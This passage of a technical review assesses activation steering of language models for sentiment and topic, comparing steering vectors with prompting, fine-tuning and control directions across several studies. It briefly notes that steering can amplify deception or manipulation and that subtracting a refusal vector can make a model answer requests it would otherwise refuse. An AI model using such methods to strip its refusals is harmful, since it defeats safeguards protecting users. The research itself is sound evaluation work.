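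Higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversals. In the datasets where steering worked badly, the two distributions overlapped considerably. Trained classifiers could find other directions with little or no overlap, but this is weak evidence that those directions would steer better, because Braun trained and evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 states. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

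Researchers can compute both measures before steering, so they can use them as a warning that a vector may be unreliable. Neither measure has been shown to cause reliable steering. Braun suggests that both may depend on whether the model represents the behaviour along one consistent direction. The evidence also comes from one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well the measures would predict whether steering can control the sentiment or topic of a generated paragraph.

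### From one attribute to another

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared a broader range of attributes and had the model write full responses. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, each from 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the responses showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

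| Type of behaviour | Examples | Average score with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour | deception, manipulation | 71.3 |
| Character types | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 |

Results for the fifth type, style and format, varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing but often failed for capital letters.

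Bas and Novak argue that steering can amplify a general tendency but is poor at supplying knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This limit could also apply to steering topic, since a vector that makes a model use scientific words does not necessarily help it say anything specific about science.

The ranking is less certain than it appears from the averages. The scores measure how much of a behaviour the steered text contains, not how much steering added, so a model that is already agreeable starts with a higher score for agreeableness. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, character types and style cues reached the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, so the order seems to depend on how one chooses the strength. The steered responses also averaged only 49.3 out of 100 for coherence.

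### Does a larger difference predict success?

Bas and Novak also tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples predicted better steering. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait score was −0.045. With so few behaviours, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.32 and 0.24, so the result counts against a strong relationship but doesn't rule out a weak one.

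This result appears to conflict with Braun's, but d′ divides the separation by the spread of the examples, and Bas and Novak's measure does not. Suppose the averages for one attribute are 10 apart with a spread of 10, and those for another are 2 apart with a spread of 0.5. The first attribute has the larger separation, but its d′ is 1, compared with 4 for the second.

It is also unclear which quantity Bas and Novak correlated with success. One passage describes it as the difference between hidden states, and another as the difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. The difference in trait scores measures how clearly the example texts show the behaviour and does not directly measure their hidden states.

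Even if they measured hidden states, the findings don't fully agree. In Braun's data, the datasets that steered well had longer vectors, meaning a larger distance between the two averages. Steering strength may partly explain the disagreement. Braun and colleagues mostly used a strength of 1 without rescaling the vectors, so a longer vector pushed the model harder. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, which could compensate for differences in length. To settle the matter, someone would have to calculate d′ and the cosine measure for all 50 behaviours and compare them with the change in trait score.

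The length of a vector is a poor guide for another reason, which is that some of it can be noise. If n independent differences have a true average v and a total variance s² around it, the expected squared length of their measured average is

‖v‖² + s²/n

If the true length is 2 and the variance is 100, the measured vector has a typical length of about 4.9 with five examples and about 2.1 with 200. Averaging over more examples removes noise, which makes the vector both shorter and more accurate. In Bas and Novak's tests, adding examples likewise reduced the raw difference but improved steering. In the example they show, a vegan persona, larger training sets also allowed stronger steering before the results deteriorated.

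### From one model or language to another

For sentiment, the clearest comparison comes from the multilingual word lists of Laurent and colleagues. They gave 1,000 neutral openings in each of 11 languages to three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and steered the continuations toward positive or negative sentiment. A continuation counted as a success if GPT-4.1 detected the intended sentiment and a separate program detected the right language. The table gives the percentage of successes for six of the languages.

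| Language | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3 | 65.8 | 45.1 |
| German | 90.5 | 53.4 | 46.1 |
| Chinese | 86.2 | 33.1 | 48.0 |
| Indonesian | 82.0 | 37.0 | 46.8 |
| Hausa | 58.9 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Sundanese | 27.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

The same method, with the same word lists, was more than twice as successful in Gemma as in Qwen for English. It worked best in Gemma for every language. It worked better in Llama than in Qwen for English and German, but worse for Chinese and Indonesian. A good result in one model or language is therefore weak evidence that the method will work as well in another.

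In many of the failures with Qwen and Llama, the text stayed neutral. This is less harmful than the reversals that Tan and colleagues found, because a neutral text is usually closer to the intended result than a text with the opposite sentiment.

The difference between languages may come partly from the length of the steering vector relative to the model's hidden states. In Gemma, the multilingual vector had a length of about 5,000 at full strength, while typical hidden states had a length of about 2,000 for Javanese and were longer for English. Laurent and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the strength for each language.

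The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic. For each model and language, the researchers tried three sets of layers and reported the set with the highest rate. They did not measure fluency quantitatively, so a continuation could count as a success even if it was awkward or barely coherent. Native speakers checked GPT-4.1's ratings, but the researchers still caution that it may rate sentiment incorrectly in languages such as Sundanese and Javanese.

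Tan and colleagues found more consistency between models. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7b tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14b, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The two results are compatible because a rank correlation compares the order of the behaviours, not the size of the effects. If one model responded half as strongly as another to every vector, the correlation would be perfect. Laurent and colleagues studied only sentiment, so their results show that the size of the effect differs between models, but not whether the order of attributes would also differ.

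The widest comparison of models, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva et al., 2025), tested DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, and two kinds of vector that convey a task, such as translating a word. It covered up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many showed no improvement and some got worse. The results show that success in a few models can be misleading, but they do not give a failure rate for sentiment or topic vectors, because the study did not test them.

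### When the prompt changes

A vector built from one kind of prompt may have to work with another. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually still worked, with a rank correlation between the two conditions of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average with the added instructions, especially in Qwen.

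The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation was weak, but it suggests that a vector may transfer worst when people steer a model toward something it would not normally do, which is a common goal.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *FaithSteer-BENCH* around this kind of change. They choose one steering strength for each method on separate data and keep it for every test, as a company might in a finished product. A method must then pass three tests, called gates, by producing the target behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserving the model's general abilities, and continuing to work when the prompts change.

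The changes include assigning the model a role, rewording the template around the question, and encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The table gives the average probability of the target answer on multiple-choice questions about hallucination, using vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition.

| Model | Unsteered, ordinary prompt | Steered, ordinary prompt | Steered, role added | Steered, template reworded | Steered, Base64 |
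|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Roles and rewording weakened steering in Llama-2-7B but made almost no difference in Qwen, partly because steering had little effect there to begin with. In Llama-2-13B, adding a role raised the probability from 0.75 to 0.86 on questions about refusing requests.

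Encoding the questions in Base64 lowered every model's score to about 0.5, which is chance with two possible answers. This may have little to do with steering, since a model that cannot decode the question has to guess even when it is not steered. Isolating the effect of steering would require comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same encoded questions.

The benchmark's robustness measure has a related weakness. It divides the steered model's probability of giving the target answer after the change by its probability before, and the lowest ratio must reach a pass mark. In Ding and colleagues' results for refusal, which cover two steering methods in each of four models, none of the eight combinations passed all three tests. Only Contrastive Activation Addition in Gemma-7B passed the robustness test. The probability of the target answer fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so it retained 83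 per cent. With the same method in Llama-2-7B, the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51, retaining 66 per cent, and the combination failed. Gemma ended with a lower probability than Llama but passed because it started closer to the level of guessing.

The results on ordinary prompts do not depend on this measure. All eight combinations failed the first test, which combines absolute performance, improvement over the unsteered model and consistency between inputs. Some looked successful when judged on only one of these criteria. In Llama-2-7B, for instance, Contrastive Activation Addition raised the probability of the target answer for refusal from 0.65 to 0.77.

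### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Braun's two measures help predict how a dataset as a whole will respond, but not which inputs will move the wrong way. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation for these differences between inputs. Like the linear representation hypothesis, their account gives each concept a fixed direction, but it does not assume that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

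Let r be the hidden state for one input, and r_c a state that would express the target concept fluently. The ideal change is the difference between them, which the hypothesis treats as a sum of contributions from many concepts:

g = r_c − r = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is its contribution. The cylinder's axis runs along g. Each contribution has one part along the axis and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel out because the total lies on the axis.

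A steering vector averaged over many examples rarely points exactly along the axis for a given input. It may deviate toward the target concept's component perpendicular to the axis, which makes steering more effective, or toward the components of competing concepts, which weakens or delays it. Gao and colleagues describe these deviations in a plane perpendicular to the axis, which they divide into sectors by their effect on steering. Both the axis and the plane vary by input, so the same vector can fall into a helpful sector for one input and an unhelpful one for another.

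Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the ideal change is (2, 0), the sum of (1.5, 1) from the target concept and (0.5, −1) from all the competing concepts. The steering vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are equally close to the ideal, each with a cosine of 0.97. But the first is closer in direction to the target concept's part than the second is, and further from the competing concepts' part, so under the hypothesis, the first should work better.

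Now suppose the target contributes (1.5, −1) and the others (0.5, 1). The ideal change is still (2, 0), but the second vector should now work better, so we can't tell which deviation will help from the ideal change alone. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of the deviation from such differences, but not whether it falls in a helpful sector. If so, one could predict a vector's overall tendency but not its effect on a particular input.

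Experiments with 100 concepts, several models and different steering methods reportedly showed the predicted structure. The cancellation at right angles to the axis is not evidence for it, because the axis is defined in a way that makes this happen with any set of vectors. The claim to test is that vectors equally close to the axis have different effects depending on which way they deviate from it.

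The argument from limited dimensions is also weaker than it first appears, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The overlap between any two concepts could therefore be very small, and experiments would have to show whether many small overlaps add up to a reversal. Gao and colleagues also cite the apparent disagreement between Braun's results and those of Bas and Novak as motivation, but the two studies measured separation differently and may not disagree.

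The hypothesis does fit one of Braun's findings. Vectors built from different prompts had similar success rates on a dataset but often succeeded on different inputs, which we would expect if each vector deviated from the ideal in its own way. If the hypothesis is right, better training examples might make steering work on a larger share of inputs without making it possible to predict which ones will fail, so an operator would still have to steer each text and check the result.

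## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and random directions

A steering vector that raises sentiment scores on nearly every input may still be a poor choice, because adding one sentence to the prompt might raise them more. The vector's effect might also come from something other than sentiment. To rule out both possibilities, researchers have to compare steering with other methods, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and compare the vector with ones that weren't chosen to represent sentiment, such as random directions.

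### What a fair test needs

Early papers on steering often relied on a few striking samples or on multiple-choice questions. Pres, Ruis, Lubana and Krueger objected to this in *Towards reliable evaluation of behavior steering interventions in LLMs* (2024). According to *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), Pres et al. wanted tests to use contexts that resemble real use, account for the model's probabilities, compare behaviours in a standard way, and include explicit baselines. When they tested Contrastive Activation Addition under these conditions, it was less effective on several behaviours than earlier reports had suggested.

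Realistic contexts are usually open-ended text, since a vector that shifts a model's choice between A and B may not usefully change a paragraph it writes. Probabilities matter because a real change can be missed in sampled text. If steering raises the chance of a positive review from 5 to 15 per cent, a handful of samples may well look the same as before.

Comparing methods on the same tasks matters because methods tend to do well on the tasks their inventors chose. Brumley and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of vector on the same tasks. Function vectors, which represent a task such as translating a word, did well on such tasks but moved sentiment in the wrong direction. In-Context Vectors were better at shifting general behaviour but did poorly on the word-level tasks.

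Baselines also need serious effort. If researchers spend days choosing a steering vector's layer and strength, then compare it with the untuned prompt "be positive", the result mostly reflects the difference in effort.

Researchers need to choose the steering strength on separate texts from those used to evaluate it. Suppose a vector has no effect, and a researcher tries 20 strengths on one small set of texts. If chance moves each average score by about 0.1, the best of the 20 will typically look about 0.19 better than no steering. Scoring the chosen strength on new texts removes this apparent gain.

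The last requirement is a control direction, a vector of similar strength that should not represent the attribute. It shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the model.

### Steering scored against prompts

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, attempted such a comparison at scale. Its 500 concepts are short descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. A language model wrote the training examples for each concept. The researchers then tested whether each method could make instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include the concept in their answers to ordinary requests. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept. For the steering methods, the researchers chose a strength for each concept using half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

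The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for the concept (c), following the request (i) and fluency (f):

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), with S = 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, slightly less than the ordinary average of 1.67. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where the ordinary average would be 1.33, so a method gets no credit for forcing in the concept if that ruins the answer.

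Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen obtained with SAE features show how this scoring works. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered toward alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and then advised responsible drinking. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, which gave an overall score of 1.5. Asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered toward China recommended the Forbidden City. This answer also scored 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but its overall score was 0 because it scored 0 for the request.

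The table gives the average scores. Each model has two columns because the researchers steered it at two different layers, with a separate set of concepts for each layer.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
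| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

LoRA trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Prompting outperformed LoRA in every setting tested, and by a wide margin in the larger model. On average, the difference of means scored about a quarter as much as prompting, and SAE features scored less than a fifth as much.

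Averages this low are largely due to answers that scored zero. If every successful answer scored 1.5, an average of 0.165 would mean that one answer in nine succeeded, and 0.239 would mean about one in six. With prompting, at least 45 per cent of the answers must have scored above zero, because the maximum score is 2.

The prompting score rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the difference of means averaged 0.24 in both. Braun and colleagues also found that prompting improved with model size in their summarization experiments. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, found that plain instructions were about the best option overall.

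Like an ordinary steering vector, ReFT-r1 uses a single direction per concept, but it finds the direction by training the steered model to produce example texts. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means and came close to LoRA. Much of the weakness of the difference of means therefore seems to come from the averaging rather than from using one direction. This agrees with the experiments of Subramani and colleagues, whose optimised vectors could each encode a whole sentence.

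AxBench is still an imperfect guide to sentiment and topic control. Its concepts are whatever the feature labels happened to describe, and most of them are hard to fit naturally into a response to a request such as translating a greeting.

### Better labels for SAE features

An SAE learns its features without labels, so each feature has to be labelled afterwards. Language models generated the labels in Neuronpedia's catalogue. A poor AxBench score could therefore mean that a feature steers badly, or that it steers well toward something other than its label. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the second explanation with human-written labels.

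Their source was Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They used 11 forums, including sports, law, chemistry and cooking, and matched features to tags in three steps:

1. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens at which a feature was active, and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold.
2. They scored each pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1, which is high only if most predictions are right and most of the tagged posts are found. The version they used corrects for how common a tag is.
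3. They dropped tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts and features with little measured influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

To steer, they fixed the chosen feature at a value α at every token. If z is the feature's current activity and w its direction, this amounts to

h′ = h + (α − z)w

so the push is smaller where the feature is already active. They tried 20 values of α for each feature on 20 requests, chose the best value on part of the requests and scored it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

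In Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums matched AxBench's LoRA baseline, which was about 0.6 for that model. SAE features had scored 0.14 to 0.19 in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose, possibly because a label like "baseball" is easier for a model to act on than many of the automatic labels.

The gap between features and prompts mostly disappeared when only the concept rating was counted, so steered answers were about as likely as prompted ones to contain the topic. Most of the remaining difference must come from fluency and how well the answers followed the request. One answer about Walt Disney, steered toward ornithology, described him as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches in Argentina. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage and do not recommend it for products.

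Choosing α separately for each feature probably explains little of the improvement. The paper presents this as a change from AxBench, but AxBench had also chosen a strength for each concept, though with fewer requests. When 100 random Neuronpedia features were tested in the paper's own evaluation under their original labels, the scores roughly matched AxBench's. The better results must therefore come mainly from the choice of features and their new labels. Selection mattered even without the new labels, since the chosen features also steered better than random ones under the Neuronpedia labels.

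The comparison with LoRA is less reliable than the comparison with prompting. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, whereas the features and prompts were tested on popular Stack Exchange topics. Prompting scored higher on these easier labels, and LoRA might have too. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

Errors by the judge may have lowered the features' scores. A model steered toward Spain wrote a Spanish comment in its code example, and one steered toward cavalry changed "The chicken is ready to eat" to "The horse is ready to eat". The judge gave both 0 for the concept, which made their total scores 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave some more generous ratings than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

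They also object that prompting is an unfair baseline, because companies train these models precisely to follow instructions. This is a reasonable objection if the question is how well a model represents baseball, since a prompt makes full use of that training and a steering method has to find the concept without it. But someone who only wants text about baseball has little reason to ignore the training, which is part of the product. The objection also does not apply to base models such as those that Laurent and colleagues steered, which have had no such training.

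### Steering 512 concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin make a much more favourable case for steering in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Across hundreds of concepts, they found newer and larger models easier to steer. They also report that steering can improve a model's abilities more than standard prompting does. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that their method activates concepts in ways that prompting cannot.

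Their vectors come from Recursive Feature Machines, a type of trained predictor. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) describe the procedure in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* and repeat it with 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make it". They ask the model what it thinks of each statement. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction that activates the concept, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. In each layer, they take the hidden state at one position near the end of every prompt and train a predictor f to identify the prompts that had the instruction.

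They then combine the gradients of f at all n hidden states into the matrix

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

and the steering vector is its leading eigenvector, the direction along which the predictions are most sensitive on average. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so this direction is just the classifier's weights. A nonlinear predictor can also pick up patterns that a straight boundary misses. At generation time, the researchers add each layer's vector at every token.

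Because the steering vector captures the difference that a written instruction makes, the obvious baseline is the instruction itself. To show an advantage, steering has to do something the instruction could not, such as have a stronger effect than any wording would or override the model's training. For example, subtracting a refusal vector can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and finding a prompt with the same effect may take considerable work. Models already comply with most requests for cheerful text or text about sport.

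The 512 concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, personas, academic experts, and people who love a particular place. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that success in Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on which token position the hidden states came from. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. The table gives the percentage of concepts they could steer with each of three choices: the token used in the *Science* paper (the marker that closes the turn's heading), the marker that opens the heading, and a rule that picks a token for each layer.

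| Class | Closing marker | Opening marker | Chosen for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Places | 20.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 46.4 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 36.3 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 |
| Average | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

Steering with the original token worked for nearly every mood but hardly any fears. Using the token two positions earlier reversed much of this pattern. In each layer, the rule in the last column picks whichever of the four tokens attends most to the added instruction, on the assumption that this token carries most of the concept. The rule uses only attention, not the steered text, so it does not tune the choice of token on the test results. The success rate reached about 95 per cent when the method also replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention and steered only layers where that attention was clearly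 above chance.

The 99 per cent result for moods, the class closest to sentiment, is encouraging. But the percentages compare vectors with one another, not with prompts, and a count of steerable concepts cannot be compared with AxBench's average scores. The percentages do show that a negative result may be specific to one way of building the vectors. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw similar gains when they built the vectors by difference of means, so choosing the token more carefully might also have raised that method's score in AxBench. The *Science* team's next steps include adapting the steering to specific inputs, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

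### Control directions

Comparing a successful vector with prompts does not show what the vector represents. The usual check is to add a random vector of the same length. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar check by patching along a random direction, which flipped almost no predictions. Luo and colleagues argue that this kind of check is too easy to pass.

They point out, to begin with, that vectors of equal length are not equally forceful, since the model may be very sensitive to one direction and barely respond to another. They therefore scaled each vector until it changed the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original probability of a token and p′ the steered one, it is

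KL = Σ p log(p / p′)

summed over all tokens. It is zero when steering changes nothing. In the first soup example, where "cold" fell from 67 to 21 per cent, it is about 0.47.

The main experiment used Qwen3-14B and a Contrastive Activation Addition vector against sycophancy, tested on 128 two-way choices. It did not test sentiment. The vector raised the logit of the wanted answer relative to the other by 4.23 on average. Luo and colleagues compared it with 960 controls, 320 of each kind:

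- Random vectors could point anywhere in the hidden-state space.
- PCA vectors were random combinations of the eight directions along which the hidden states vary most.
- Coin-flip vectors used the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but a coin decided for each pair which text counted as positive.

The random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, and none matched the real vector's 4.23. Their average was 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect, a surprisingly large share for directions unrelated to sycophancy. One possible reason is that disturbing a model with a strong habit of agreeing can only make it less agreeable. The gap is larger in terms of odds, since an effect of 1.12 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 3, while 4.23 multiplies them by about 69.

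The coin-flip vectors came much closer to the original effect. The top 5 per cent had an effect of at least 4.12, or 97 per cent of the original, and four of the 320 exceeded the original. By Luo and colleagues' rule, this gives a p-value of 5/321, or about 1.6 per cent, just above the 1 per cent threshold they had set in advance.

A control vector made by flipping a coin for each pair can contain the direction it should exclude, so it would be wrong to conclude that sycophancy labels hardly matter. In the earlier example, the differences within two pairs were (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1), with entries for sentiment, food and length. If both coins agree, averaging gives (2, 0, 1) or its opposite. If they disagree, it gives (0, 1, 0) or its opposite, which contains only food. Half of the controls therefore lie along the same line as the original vector, and a quarter point the same way.

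Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage. With many pairs, the cosine between a coin-flip vector and the real one varies around zero with a spread of roughly

A = √( average of (dᵢ · u)² / average of ‖dᵢ‖² )

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the real vector scaled to length one. Adding pairs does not reduce the spread. In Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors. A quarter of the coin-flip vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

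The leak is worst for concepts whose pairs differ most consistently. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, each coin-flip vector, once scaled to equal strength, would be the real vector or its opposite, and no test could tell them apart. Flipping exactly half of the pairs avoids this because it cancels whatever all the pairs share. Luo and colleagues used a balanced scheme of this type, with eight flips in every 16 pairs, in a later set of tests. A vector for continuing English text in French passed against all three kinds of control in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxicity passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes disappear under a slight departure from the assumption that either order within a pair was equally likely.

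### What the controls imply for "the sentiment direction"

The 960 controls also show how closely a vector has to match the original to have a similar effect. The table groups them by their cosine similarity to the original.

| Cosine with the real vector | Average effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
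| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect clearly depends on direction, and reversing the real vector gave −3.90. But a vector with a cosine of 0.30 to the original, or 73 degrees away, still had nearly three-quarters of its effect. A researcher who found that vector first and tested it only against random ones could easily have named it the anti-sycophancy direction. Luo and colleagues caution that the table pools different kinds of control and covers one behaviour in one layer of one model.

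Sentiment vectors may have a similar problem. For Du and colleagues' texts, A would be about 0.41 to 0.55, the same as the cosine between a typical difference and their shared sentiment direction. Simple coin-flip controls for sentiment would then leak almost as much as they did for sycophancy, and readers would need the cosines to interpret any study that used them.

Vectors for related concepts would be a stricter control, because many of them overlap. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derived 1,036 concept vectors from stories. In one layer of a Qwen model, their variation was equivalent to that of about ten equally important directions. In the middle layers, the average of all the concept vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with a separate direction derived from reviews. This average also separated positive from negative reviews. A vector built for gratitude or triumph could therefore also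 raise a sentiment score. It is unknown whether a cosine of 0.3 would account for as much of the effect on sentiment as it did for sycophancy.

A higher score on the intended attribute doesn't establish what the vector represents, as another test by Luo and colleagues shows. They gave two models 64 facts in two versions, one in which the user stated the fact wrongly and one in which the user was right, and scored the responses in two ways. Steering against sycophancy raised the score for correcting mistaken users in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but in three it also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right. The vector seems to have made the models contradict users in general.

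A similar test for sentiment would add the "positive" vector while the model writes reviews that must reach a negative verdict. The reviews should become milder if the vector represents positive sentiment, but fiercer if it represents emotional intensity, which a comparison of positive with neutral text can easily pick up.

Such tests need to evaluate finished text. When three people rated free-form answers about the 64 facts, steering made DeepSeek give the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without making it contradict users who were right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points, even though steering had strongly shifted its choices between two answers. A language-model judge could not replace the raters because its agreement with them was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Luo and colleagues had required at least 0.80.
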